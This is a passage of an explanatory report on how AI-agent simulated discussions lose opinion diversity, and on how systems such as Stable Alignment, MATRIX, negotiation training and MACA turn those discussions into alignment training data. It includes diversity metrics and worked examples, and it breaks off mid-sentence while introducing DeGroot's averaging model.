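# Loss of Diversity in Simulated Deliberation and Its Use as AI Alignment Data

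## What simulated deliberation is and how loss of diversity is measured

Simulated deliberation is group discussion of a contested question in which language models play every participant. Researchers use it to study how opinions spread and to approximate a public whose views would be expensive to collect. Some AI developers also use it to produce alignment data, meaning the examples, ratings or comparisons they use to train a model to act on human values. In several recent experiments, the participants agreed much more at the end than at the start. If reasonable positions disappeared during the discussion, the training data no longer contain them. Judging such data therefore requires a way to describe how a discussion ended and to measure how much variety it lost.

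### A discussion among four agents

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 25 language agents whether government policy should put environmental goals or economic growth first. A language agent is a language model with a role, some memory and a place in the discussion. The developer writes a persona for each agent, describing the person it is to speak as. For example, an imagined group of four could consist of an accountant strongly for growth, a factory worker who leans the same way because the plant employs half the town, a teacher who leans towards the environment, and a nurse strongly for it. Often the same model voices all the agents, and only the personas differ.

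A simulated society is a set of agents that read and answer one another over several rounds. In the first round, each agent writes a few sentences without reading the others' texts. The accountant agent asks who will pay for the transition, and the nurse agent describes patients in a heat wave. In the second round, each agent receives its own earlier text along with texts from the others and answers the question again. Later rounds repeat this step, usually with all agents answering at the same time.

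The interaction graph is a network of agents whose links show which agents read which others. In a fully connected graph, every agent reads every other. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also used trees and chains. If the four agents form a chain from accountant to worker to teacher to nurse, the nurse learns of the accountant's question only if the worker and the teacher both repeat it.

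Fadel and colleagues had each agent declare a stance and a confidence along with its reasoning, but showed the other agents only the reasoning, so they could not just count declared stances. They also placed the starting stances symmetrically around neutral, so if a group ends up on one side, an initial majority cannot be the reason. Wan and colleagues gave each agent an initial yes-or-no opinion and its own share of the facts, which let the researchers track both facts and opinions.

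### Why developers want the transcripts

Training a model on human values normally requires people to write good answers, or to compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which yields a preference pair. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, warn that such annotation can be "prohibitively expensive at scale" and that its style and quality vary. Simulated discussions can run in parallel, without waiting for human annotators. For example, in *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model on negotiations between opposed personas over 1,100 machine-written dilemmas, with no human annotation.

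Liu and colleagues' second reason is that people acquire norms by saying something, getting a reaction and adjusting, whereas language models learn from a fixed body of text with no such exchange. A simulated society is meant to supply that exchange, and its transcript records criticism, ratings and revised answers as well as the final verdict. The survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) likewise treats simulated interaction as a more scalable way to gather training signals.

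The argument from cost is hard to dispute, but the argument from human norms rests on an analogy that is weaker than it looks. People bring their own life experience to a discussion, whereas the four agents above are one model given four personas, each a sentence or two long. The model has a prior, meaning an answer it tends towards whatever persona it is given. If the agents revert to that answer during the discussion, the transcript records one model's opinion several times.

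### Four ways to end

The four agents might compromise on strict environmental rules, phased in slowly, with paid retraining at the plant, so that each concern still shapes the answer. They might instead reach one-sided convergence, where every agent that holds a stance is on the same side. In this case, the accountant and the worker now write that the environment comes first, and the agents no longer mention the plant. In polarization, the worker adopts the accountant's firmer position and the teacher adopts the nurse's, leaving two firm camps on opposite sides. The fourth possible outcome is lasting variety, where the agents still hold several different positions, perhaps better argued than before.

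The literature uses "polarization" loosely. *Understanding Polarization*, by Bramson, Grim and colleagues, distinguishes nine phenomena that go by the name. Social psychologists speak of "group polarization" when discussion makes a group more extreme than its members were at first, as when a jury moves together towards a harsher award. This report calls the jury's shift one-sided convergence and uses "polarization" only for a split into two camps.

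Experimenters also define these categories differently. Fadel and colleagues use "consensus" only for runs in which all stances are identical, wherever they lie on the scale. They use "one-sided convergence" for the other runs in which one side is empty. A unanimous group at a pole therefore counts as consensus in their tables but as one-sided convergence here. They call a result "near convergence" if the smaller side keeps at most a quarter of the agents, and "diverse" if it keeps more. They apply all these classes only to groups that lost more variety than the same agents did without discussion.

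### Three measures and what each one misses

Measuring the spread of opinion across texts requires converting each text's position to a number. Fadel and colleagues used seven labels from "strongly against" to "strongly for", coded from −1 to +1 in steps of about a third. A separate model assigned the labels without access to the persona behind each text. Its label matched a researcher's in 61.8% of 1,473 hand-labelled texts and was within one step in 92.5%. Its errors were mostly towards the extremes, so a small difference in extremity between two groups is weak evidence that they really differ.

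Write $x_i$ for the stance of agent $i$, $N$ for the number of agents and $\bar{x}$ for the group mean. Stance variance is the mean squared distance from that mean:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

On a stance scale from −1 to +1, the diversity measure ranges from 0, when everyone holds the same stance, to 1, when half the group is at each extreme.

Stance entropy ignores distances and looks only at how evenly the agents fill the categories. With $p_k$ for the share of agents in category $k$,

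$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where an empty category contributes nothing. Entropy is zero when all agree, and it reaches its maximum when every category holds the same share.

The mean distance from neutral records how firmly the agents hold their positions, whichever side they are on:

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|x_i|$$

For four agents the end states might look like this:

| End state | Stances | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Mean distance from neutral |
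|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization | −1, −1, +1, +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-sided convergence | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lasting variety | −1, −⅓, +⅓, +1 | 0.56 | 2 | 0.67 |

No single column separates all four. Variance and entropy are both zero for the compromise and for the group that has gone entirely to one side. Mean distance from neutral differs between those two, but it is the same for the one-sided group and the two hostile camps. A polarization index would not separate all four either, because the usual definition, set out in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026), requires it to be zero at every consensus, wherever on the scale that consensus lies.

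Variance and mean distance together distinguish the four rows. Real groups are less clear-cut, so it helps to measure the distance of the group mean from neutral, $|\bar{x}|$, which Fadel and colleagues also report. It equals $E$ exactly when no two agents are on opposite sides of neutral. In the polarized group, $E$ is 1 but $|\bar{x}|$ is 0 because the opposing positions average to neutral. In the one-sided group, both are 1.

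Fadel and colleagues call a fall in variance homogenization, but such a fall doesn't always mean that a group is moving towards agreement. Suppose the accountant and the worker meet halfway between their positions, and the teacher and the nurse do the same. The stances go from (−1, −⅓, +⅓, +1) to (−⅔, −⅔, +⅔, +⅔). Variance drops from 0.56 to 0.44, even though a spread-out group has split into two camps. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) raises this objection to variance as a measure of polarization. The common alternative, Sarle's bimodality coefficient, combines the skew of a distribution with the weight of its tails. It has the opposite problem because it doesn't measure how far apart the camps are. In a large sample, it reaches its maximum whenever the stances take exactly two values, however close those values are.

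Entropy also has limits. It ignores how far apart opinions are, so two agents at 0 and two at +⅓ score one bit, the same as two at each pole, although their variance is only 0.03. It also depends on the number of categories. Wan and colleagues computed entropy over only yes and no, and with that coding the last row of the table would fall to one bit, the same as polarization. Entropy is still better than counting clusters of opinion, because it accounts for their sizes. *Mathematical measures of societal polarisation* (2022) gives the example of a simulation that ends with many clusters, one of which holds 85% of the agents. The count suggests a divided group, although there is nearly a consensus. If three small clusters share the other 15% equally, $2^H$ is about 1.8, so the group is about as varied as one with 1.8 equally popular positions, even though it has four clusters. The review *Opinion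 dynamics* (2025) describes a closely related "effective number of opinions", adapted from the way political scientists count parties.

All of these numbers measure the spread of stances and don't depend on who reads whom. The variance would be the same whether the accountant and the worker read only each other or only the teacher and the nurse. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) therefore distinguishes dispersion from segregation, the degree to which agents link mainly to like-minded agents, and reports that the two can move in opposite directions. Segregation figures need to be checked against variance, because once nearly everyone agrees, nearly every link joins two agents from the same camp, and the network looks like an echo chamber even if stance has no effect on who links to whom.

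Finally, a loss needs something to compare it with. Agents asked the same question ten times may change their answers without reading anyone. A solo reference measures this: the same agents answer again over the same rounds and see only their own earlier texts. Fadel and colleagues subtract one final variance from the other,

$$C = \sigma^2_{\text{solo}} - \sigma^2_{\text{group}}$$

so that a positive $C$ is the loss that comes from reading one another. Suppose the variance starts at 0.56 and ends at 0.36 in the solo run and at 0.06 in the group run. The group has lost 0.50, but only 0.30 of that belongs to the discussion. The correction is not a formality, since in their experiments solo agents lost 44% of their variance on average.

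### Consensus collapse

The numbers measure where agents end up, but not how they got there. Four agents with stances at zero may have worked out a compromise, or each may have retreated to "it depends". Wan and colleagues distinguish these cases by what happens to the evidence. A group can converge because it has integrated the relevant facts, or because it has discarded the facts and minority concerns that made the question hard. To find out which had happened, they broke each issue into short factual statements and checked after every round which statements still appeared in the agents' texts.

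"Consensus collapse" here means the second kind of convergence, a collapse into consensus in which positions disappear without having been answered or combined with others. This happens if the accountant's objection about cost stops appearing even though nobody has shown how to meet it. The phrase could also suggest that a consensus has broken down, and authors use it differently. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) applies it to a panel of model judges whose disagreement gives way to unanimity, which is close to the sense used here. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses it for cases where a vote among agents rejects a correct answer that some of them had already produced. That sense requires a correct answer, which contested questions of value seldom offer.

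### Which diversity a model should have

How much a loss of diversity matters depends on what the trained model is for. Pluralistic alignment is the aim of having a model represent the range of reasonable human views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it, and a discussion can damage one form without affecting another.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response to a question covers all the reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Overton pluralism is measured by coverage, the share of reasonable positions that a response contains. Entropy is a rough guide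 to coverage within a group of agents. Zero entropy means only one position is left, but a low value above zero doesn't show how many positions are covered, because a position held by one agent in a hundred still counts. Stance measures can also miss pluralism in a text that the agents agree on. If a question has four reasonable answers, four agents may all endorse a text that sets out each one fairly. The variance of their stances is then zero, even though the text is Overton-pluralistic. A known risk of Overton pluralism is false balance, which occurs when someone draws the window too wide and includes unreasonable answers.

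Steerable pluralism requires a model to answer faithfully from a perspective it is told to take. Group spread is nearly useless as a test of this. If the accountant and the worker swapped positions with the teacher and the nurse, every persona would be on the opposite side, but variance, entropy and mean distance from neutral would stay the same. The relevant measure is the distance between each agent's stance and the view its persona calls for, though this takes judgement because a persona may describe somebody open to persuasion. Sorensen and colleagues also note that broad personas risk reducing the people they represent to stereotypes.

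Of the three, distributional pluralism has the strictest requirement for human data. A model has it if it gives each answer as often as a particular population does. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two widely used benchmarks for this, both built on opinion surveys. More variety does not always bring a model closer to the population. If 75% of a population stands at +1 and 25% at −1, a simulated society that splits evenly has higher entropy (1 bit against 0.81) and higher variance (1 against 0.75), but it misrepresents the population. The right measure is a distance between the two distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance opinions would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, a quarter of the agents would have to move from −1 to +1, a distance of 2, so the Wasserstein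 distance is 0.5. The calculation requires that someone has chosen a population and surveyed it, and for many open-ended questions no such data exist.

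## How simulated discussions become alignment data

Before a discussion among agents can train a model, the developer has to convert it into a format that a training algorithm accepts, and each format requires a decision about which text is better. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers, so somebody has to pick the examples. Preference training uses pairs of answers, so somebody has to mark the better one in each pair. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write text that scores highly, so it needs a scoring rule. In the discussion of environmental policy, the accountant's point about cost survives the conversion only if the decision about which text is better favours a text that contains it.

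Developers have written that rule in several ways. Some systems reward agents for agreeing. Others do not instruct the agents to agree but still keep only one answer to each question.

### Revision towards peer approval

Stable Alignment, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, is now dated. Its agents ran on GPT-3 models and GPT-4, and it trained LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta. It is still worth following step by step because the pressure to agree enters at several points.

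Liu and colleagues built three simulated societies, each with a different underlying model and 100 agents on a 10 by 10 grid. The agents answered 9,662 questions from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected for training assistants. Liu and colleagues' example of these "controversial" questions is a request for advice on stealing from a cash register without getting caught. That question leaves little room for reasonable disagreement. The agents had no personas. The prompt for drafting an answer gave each agent only its number, from 1 to 100, and its earlier answers to similar questions. Differences between agents in the same society could therefore come only from chance in the model's output and from each agent's memory.

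A single exchange worked as follows:

1. An agent received a question and searched its memory for a similar one. If it found a close match, its earlier answer went into the prompt as a constraint on the new draft.
2. The agent sent the draft to some of the agents within range. Each returned a rating from 1 to 7 for how well the draft fitted "shared social values", with a reason, and a second rating for how much it would like to continue the conversation.
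3. The first agent revised its draft in the light of this feedback and stored the revision in memory.
4. Observer agents, which ran on ChatGPT and had no memory, rated both the draft and the revision.

The simulation stopped when the product of the two average ratings, for alignment and for engagement, no longer rose.

This procedure favours agreement, even though nobody votes. A draft that departs from what the neighbours regard as shared values receives a low rating, and the agent revises it to earn a better one. The revised version is kept in memory, and later answers have to be consistent with it. Liu and colleagues intend this: they write that each stored answer reflects "a group consensus rather than an individual opinion". This does no harm for the cash register question. But if the teacher and the nurse gave the accountant's case for growth low ratings, the accountant would revise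 it and then have to keep later answers consistent with the revision.

Liu and colleagues built 169,000 training samples from these exchanges, but they give lower counts for two public releases, about 42,000 and 93,800. Some samples contain several rated answers to one question. Others pair an answer with written feedback to teach the model to explain a judgement. A third kind puts a bad answer into the prompt and asks for a better one, to prepare the model for users who try to persuade it to misbehave. The dataset therefore includes low-rated answers, but only as examples to avoid.

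The loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small, shows how this works. Let $J_i$ be the ordinary fine-tuning loss on answer $i$, which is lower the more likely the model is to write that answer, and let $r_i$ be the answer's rating. For a batch of answers to the same question, the total is

$$J = J_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \max\{J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)M,\; 0\}$$

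where "best" is the answer with the highest rating and $M$ is a constant that converts rating points into a required gap in loss. Liu and colleagues used four answers per batch and set $\lambda$ to 0.2.

Suppose the four answers have ratings of 7, 6, 4 and 2, their losses are 2.0, 2.3, 2.1 and 1.9, and $M$ is 0.1. The answer rated 6 must have a loss at least 0.1 above that of the best answer. It is 0.3 above, so it adds nothing. The answer rated 4 needs a gap of 0.3 and has only 0.1, so it adds 0.2. The answer rated 2 needs a gap of 0.5, but its loss is 0.1 below that of the best answer, meaning the model is currently more likely to produce it, so it adds 0.6. These penalties sum to 0.8 and are weighted by 0.2, so the total is 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 2.16. Training reduces this total by making the best answer more likely and the answers rated 4 and 2 less likely, until the gaps are wide enough.

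The formula does not account for why an answer received a low rating. It treats an answer rated 2 because it helps a thief the same as one rated 2 because the raters favour the other side of a political question.

Human raters scored the trained models from 1 to 10 on HH, a set of 200 prompts about helpfulness and harm, and on HH-Adversarial, which adds a bad answer to the end of each prompt. In the table below, Alpaca is LLaMA 7B after basic training in following instructions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train on preference pairs.

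| Model | HH | HH-Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.49 | 2.52 |
| Alpaca with plain fine-tuning on the good answers | 6.31 | 3.49 |
| DPO on the simulation data | 6.54 | 5.83 |
| Stable Alignment, rated answers only | 6.43 | 6.27 |
| Stable Alignment, all three kinds of data | 7.35 | 8.23 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 |

The large gain under adversarial prompts suggests that bad answers and written criticism are valuable training material, which plain fine-tuning throws away.

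It is less clear whether the society itself was necessary. Liu and colleagues also trained a model on data from a simulation with only one agent. It scored 7.22 on HH, a gain over Alpaca of 1.73 points, compared with 1.86 for Stable Alignment. But on a test of toxic language, where higher scores are better, Alpaca scored 10.6, the single-agent model 11.5 and the full-society model 13.7, so most of that gain depended on the group. Neither test involves questions on which reasonable people disagree.

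Liu and colleagues checked the diversity of their data by plotting the main verbs of the instructions and the objects of those verbs, and found more variety than in two other training sets. This check can't detect a loss of positions, because a dataset whose instructions ask a model to explain a tax, write a speech and plan a campaign has varied verbs and objects even if every answer takes the same side. Liu and colleagues also concede that societies of publicly available models "might predominantly reflect mainstream value judgments", and suggest that representing some groups may require models trained on data from those communities. They could have used their records of drafts and revisions to count the positions that disappeared between the two, but they report no such count.

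The survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* classifies social interaction as "environment feedback", a category for signals that come from the model's surroundings rather than from another trained model. This label fits Stable Alignment poorly because the surroundings there are trained models, which write the drafts, give the feedback and assign the ratings.

### Consequences in place of ratings

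A simulation can also inform an answer without asking anyone to approve it. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes MATRIX, a simulator that acts out what would happen if somebody followed the model's advice. A monopolylogue is a play in which one performer takes every part. Here, one language model writes the first answer, plays all the characters, referees the scene and revises the answer. Liu and colleagues instead relied on stronger models that other developers had already aligned.

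Suppose a user asks for a plan to close the polluting plant from the earlier example. The model drafts a plan, and MATRIX creates a scene with one character who carries it out, others whom it affects, such as the factory worker and the mayor, and perhaps an object whose state changes during the scene, such as the town's budget. In the experiments, a scene had at most four roles and twelve interactions. The same model also acts as a "social modulator", which checks that each action is plausible, decides which characters would notice it, and notes the harm it might cause. At the end, the modulator summarises the scene. The model uses this summary to criticise and rewrite its draft, and the new version becomes a fine-tuning example.

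In this design, the worker does not have to persuade anyone. Losing the job is a consequence in the story, so the revised plan can take it into account even if every other character wants the plant closed. This comes closer to combining concerns than having neighbours rate an opinion does. But the scene is reduced to a summary and then to a single revised answer, and a concern can be lost at either step. The modulator's notes also cover only potential harm. The accountant and the nurse may foresee the same consequences but disagree about how much each one matters, and the notes do not record that disagreement.

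In an ablation, Pang and colleagues removed parts of the training data, and the results support keeping the simulation dialogues as well as the answers. They compared each trained model with the original one, first when the trained model answered directly and then when it ran MATRIX again before answering. A model trained only on harmless answers won 89.3% of the direct comparisons, but only 21.4% when it ran MATRIX. Adding helpful answers raised the win rate with MATRIX to 63.3%, and adding the simulation dialogues raised it to 95.6%. Training on finished answers alone had probably damaged the model's ability to play the characters.

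The 30-billion-parameter version of the trained model beat Stable Alignment in 80% of comparisons on HH and lost in 4%, with GPT-4 as judge and 100 prompts from each test set. In 875 human ratings on a set of harmful requests, a 13-billion-parameter version did better than the version of GPT-4 available at the time. More roles and interactions also produced more harmless answers.

These results are strong on harmlessness, but they can't show whether the answers cover different values. Pang and colleagues' theoretical argument has the same limit. They define one method as better than another if, for every request, it is at least as likely to produce a harmless and helpful text. Under this definition, a model that always argues for the environment does as well as one that sometimes argues for growth, provided both arguments are harmless and helpful.

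### Conversations as a source of questions

*Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs through Multi-Agent Simulation* (Tang, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by many of the same researchers, uses a larger society for a different purpose. Its simulator is also called MATRIX, although the design is new, and the component that writes the training data is called MATRIX-Gen.

They started from 1,000 profiles of real users of the social network X, which a model anonymised and supplied with life goals. An algorithm then sorted the agents into 200 groups of one to ten with similar profiles. The researchers based this grouping on homophily, the sociological finding that people tend to associate with others like themselves. It also saved computing time on irrelevant exchanges. Each group has a modulator that passes news to another group if the news seems relevant there. The accountant would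 mostly meet people in finance, and the nurse people in health care. The two would hear of each other only through the modulators.

MATRIX-Gen takes a scene and an agent's persona, writes an instruction that such a person might give to an assistant, and has an aligned model write the response, so the opinions in these groups don't become training answers. For the general-purpose datasets, the aligned model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had also simulated all the agents. In every preference pair, the aligned model's response is preferred and the response of the model in training is rejected.

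The preferred answers to questions from a society of 1,000 personas all come from one model. If an accountant persona asks how a carbon tax would affect a company's accounts and a nurse persona asks how it would affect hospital heating, the data cover two effects of the tax. Any judgment in the answers about whether the tax is a good idea still comes from that model's prior.

Tang and colleagues measured diversity as the average distance between training samples after converting each to a list of numbers that represents its content. The score was 0.61 when agents did not communicate, 0.62 when they communicated at random and 0.67 when similar agents communicated. Contact between similar agents can raise the score because the measure compares samples across the whole dataset, and specialists who talk to each other can produce more specialised questions, which lie further from those of other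 groups. The score doesn't measure how many positions the data contain on any one question.

The synthetic data worked well for general training. A Llama-3-8B model trained on 20,000 synthetic examples reached a win rate of 22.7% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Meta's own instruction-trained version, which used more than 10 million examples, reached 20.6%. For training on values, the main lesson is that a varied simulated population does not necessarily produce varied answers.

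### Reward only for agreement

The systems of 2023 and 2024 first collected text, then trained on it. In the negotiation training that Anantaprayoon and colleagues published in 2026, the discussion takes place during training, and the model gets no reward unless the discussion ends in agreement.

Of the 1,100 dilemmas, 30% concern high-stakes professional decisions, 40% personal relationships and 30% everyday etiquette. For each dilemma, the program draws one of 25 pairs of opposed personas. Most pairs contrast styles of work. For example, one agent wants the cheapest option and the other wants premium resources, or one insists on a formal tone and the other on humour. A few come closer to moral outlooks, such as a pair that includes an agent devoted to personal gain. The model therefore learns to settle moral dilemmas in discussions between agents who differ mainly in working style.

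The model in training, Qwen3-14B, plays the first agent, and a frozen copy of it plays the second. They alternate for at most seven turns and see only the two most recent turns when they write. After each turn, a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether they have agreed on a concrete plan. To guard against empty consensus, its instructions sensibly exclude vague principles and reluctant surrender. They also treat it as a failure if the agents "agreed to disagree" or postponed the decision. Ending with two reasonable positions might be the most honest outcome for a hard question, but it counts the same as a conversation that made no progress.

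If the agents agree, the first agent writes up the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency". This objective, which the same group had proposed earlier, combines knowledge, benevolence, power to act and capacity for growth. If the agents don't agree, the reward is zero.

For each dilemma, the model produces eight negotiations, and training compares them with one another. The advantage of negotiation $i$, which determines whether its text becomes more or less likely, is

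$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two negotiations earn 5, five earn 4 and one ends without agreement and earns 0. The mean is 3.75 and the standard deviation about 1.48. The advantages are then about +0.85 for the best two, +0.17 for the next five and −2.5 for the failure. Training pushes the text of the failed negotiation down about three times as hard as it pushes the best ones up, regardless of why the agents failed to agree.

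The update applies only to the dialogue turns, not the final write-up, so the model learns which conversational moves lead to agreement. Developers often add a penalty that grows as a model drifts from its starting version. Anantaprayoon and colleagues set this penalty to zero because earlier work had found that the penalty restricts exploration. They still cap the size of each update, but nothing in the objective pulls the model back towards its earlier range of behaviour.

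Under the scoring instructions, the judge should reward synthesis, "where everyone wins more", over compromise, and give low marks to zero-sum framing. Many disputes have solutions that serve both sides, but one of the sample dilemmas describes a hospital with one ventilator and two critical patients, where one patient must go without. An answer that plainly states who loses and why may score lower than one that makes the conflict seem resolved.

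In another printed example of the risk, a therapist's client has confessed to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. The trained model recommends guiding the client towards a voluntary confession, adding that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated" while preserving the therapeutic relationship. But if the client refuses, the therapist still has to choose between confidentiality and justice. GPT-5.2, the judge in this comparison, preferred this answer to the untrained model's, which it criticised for promising too much about exoneration, although the trained model's answer has the same fault.

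*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trains a model in moral argument, using rewards that the model gives itself. It describes a way to write dilemmas meant to prevent a model from pretending that both sides can win. A language model extracted conflicts between two duties from four classical works, and translated each situation and both duties into formal logic. A logic program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty alone but not both together. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The researchers paired each of these with five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism and care ethics, to make 780 prompts. The check covers only the formal version of each story, so a reader might still find a way to fulfil both duties that the translation omitted.

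Negotiation training improved the skill it targeted. On held-out dilemmas, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 then compared how well solutions resolved the conflict. In the table, "single-agent model" means a model trained for Collective Agency without negotiation, and a win rate above 50% favours the negotiation-trained model. The first column shows results when the model always chose the most likely next word, and the second shows results when that choice included some randomness.

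| Comparison | Most likely words | With randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict resolution, against the original model | 57.1% | 63.0% |
| Conflict resolution, against the single-agent model | 67.7% | 72.8% |
| Collective Agency on open-ended questions, against the single-agent model | 38.4% | 40.4% |

Scores on general tests of instruction following, science and mathematics stayed about the same.

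These gains are hard to attribute to negotiation itself, because the single-agent model was trained on different questions, scored its own answers and had a small penalty for drift. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of the personas, the dilemmas or the dialogue. They also warn that faster agreement "may indicate premature compromise".

The reward is also noisy. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 successful dialogues, it gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini in 28 of them, and the correlation between the two was only 0.24. Anantaprayoon and colleagues reply that training needs only the order of the scores to be right, and that dialogues scored higher by one judge also get higher scores on average from the other. But the average rises only from 3.22 to 3.58 as the original score goes from 3 to 5. The reward separates agreement from no agreement much more sharply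 than it separates a good agreement from a mediocre one, but only about 3% of the training dialogues ended without agreement, so the penalty for not agreeing applied to few of them.

### Majority answers as preferred examples

Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA) uses agreement directly as a label. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) have three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. MACA then labels every response that reaches the final majority answer as preferred and every other response as rejected, without human input or an answer key.

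The researchers tried four ways to train on these labels, and two forms of preference learning worked best overall. One of them is DPO. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ to question $x$, its loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of a response under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the starting model, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When training starts, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63 if training doubles the probability of the majority response and halves that of the minority response.

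If all three copies agree, there is no response to reject, so the question produces no pairs. A two-to-one split produces two pairs. If all three disagree, a random tie-break picks the "majority" response, and by the paper's definition the other two count as rejected. DPO therefore trains only on questions where the copies still differ after the debate. The pairs also don't record the size of the majority. In a larger society, a response outvoted 13 to 12 would be marked as rejected just like one outvoted 24 to 1.

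Samanta and colleagues trained four small models on three sets of mathematics problems, then tested them on those sets and on other questions in mathematics, science and common sense. They did not test MACA on questions of value. Training raised the accuracy of a debating group of Llama-8B models on the MATH benchmark from 32.8% to 59.7%. Labels from the debate worked about as well as labels from the answer key, and better than labels from a majority vote without discussion. DPO on the debate majority raised a single Llama-8B model's accuracy on MATH by 17.1 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for DPO on a first-round majority.

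Part of the improvement came from better formatting. The experiments limited responses to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the smallest model often failed to state a readable answer within that limit. After training, these failures fell from 13.8% to 0.6% on one set of problems, while unanimous agreement rose from 13.4% to 43.4%. Samanta and colleagues found that the gains persisted without the limit, so formatting can't be the whole explanation.

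This is the best evidence among these systems that agreement after discussion can serve as a training label, but it comes from problems with a correct answer. A majority can be informative there because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while correct ones match. That argument does not apply if three agents out of four come to favour the environment, yet MACA would still mark the accountant's response as the worse one, even if no one had answered the point about cost. Samanta and colleagues list the amplification of existing biases as a risk and leave better use of minority reasoning to future work.

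### Selection without agreement

Other recent systems train on simulated exchanges but choose the better text on different grounds. *InspireDebate* (2025) has models debate over several rounds, scores their arguments on several dimensions and uses the higher-scoring response as the preferred one in a DPO pair. Neither side has to give way, so good cases for growth and for the environment can both enter the data as preferred examples if each outscores the argument it is paired with. However, the aim is skill in debate, and a position's real supporters may not recognise a persuasive case for it as their own. In *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026), which deals with answers about images as well as text, a generator and a critic discuss which answer is better, but a human-verified preference determines whether their exchange may be used to improve the response.

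Researchers also use the multi-agent format for safety training. Anantaprayoon and colleagues mention Self-RedTeam, a 2025 system in which an attacker and a defender train against each other to reduce harmful behaviour, and a 2024 system that uses debate to make answers more helpful and harmless. They observe that relatively few studies make resolving conflicts a training goal. There is therefore much less research on contested values than the number of multi-agent training systems suggests.

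The table shows where a dissenting position can drop out in each of the main systems, and in what form any of it remains.

| System | What it favours | Where disagreement drops out | What remains of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Alignment, Liu and colleagues | Answers with high ratings for alignment | Revision after feedback, then memory, then the loss on low-rated answers | Low-rated answers as examples to avoid, and written feedback |
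| MATRIX, Pang and colleagues | An answer revised in view of simulated harm | The summary of the scene and the single revised answer | The characters' reactions, in the simulation dialogues |
| MATRIX-Gen, Tang and colleagues | Responses from one aligned model | The step from varied personas to one model's answers | Variety in the questions |
| Negotiation training, Anantaprayoon and colleagues | Dialogues that end in a joint plan | The zero reward for ending without agreement | Opposed positions in the turns before agreement |
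| MACA, Samanta and colleagues | The majority's final answer | The labelling of responses after the debate | Minority reasoning as rejected examples |
| *InspireDebate* | Arguments with high scores | The rejection of low-scoring arguments | Strong arguments on either side |

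## What mathematical models of opinion change predict

Several of these training systems keep only the answer a discussion ends on, or mark it as the better one. What a model learns therefore depends on how discussions end. Psychologists, statisticians and physicists have studied this question since the 1950s. Their mathematical models represent each opinion as a number and set a rule for how it changes when people hear one another. The rules are simple enough that researchers can prove results about where a group's opinions will end up.

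Representing an opinion as a number leaves out most of what an agent writes, and *Opinion dynamics* notes that traditional models have largely left aside opinions in the form of text. These models are still useful as a baseline because they predict the outcome for agents that only influence one another by a known rule. If language agents reach a different outcome, something other than that rule is affecting them, and the language model's prior is an obvious candidate.

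The models are easy to compare using a group of five agents who all read each other. Their opinions start at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 (growth first) to 1 (environment first). The mean opinion is 0.4 and the variance is 0.14, compared with a maximum possible variance of 0.25 on this scale.

### Repeated averaging

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a procedure for experts who have to merge their probability estimates into one. Each expert replaces the estimate with a weighted average of everybody's estimates, and they repeat this until the numbers stop moving. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace the idea back to the social psychologist John French, who used a version with equal weights to measure how much power each member has over a group's final opinion. The rule is

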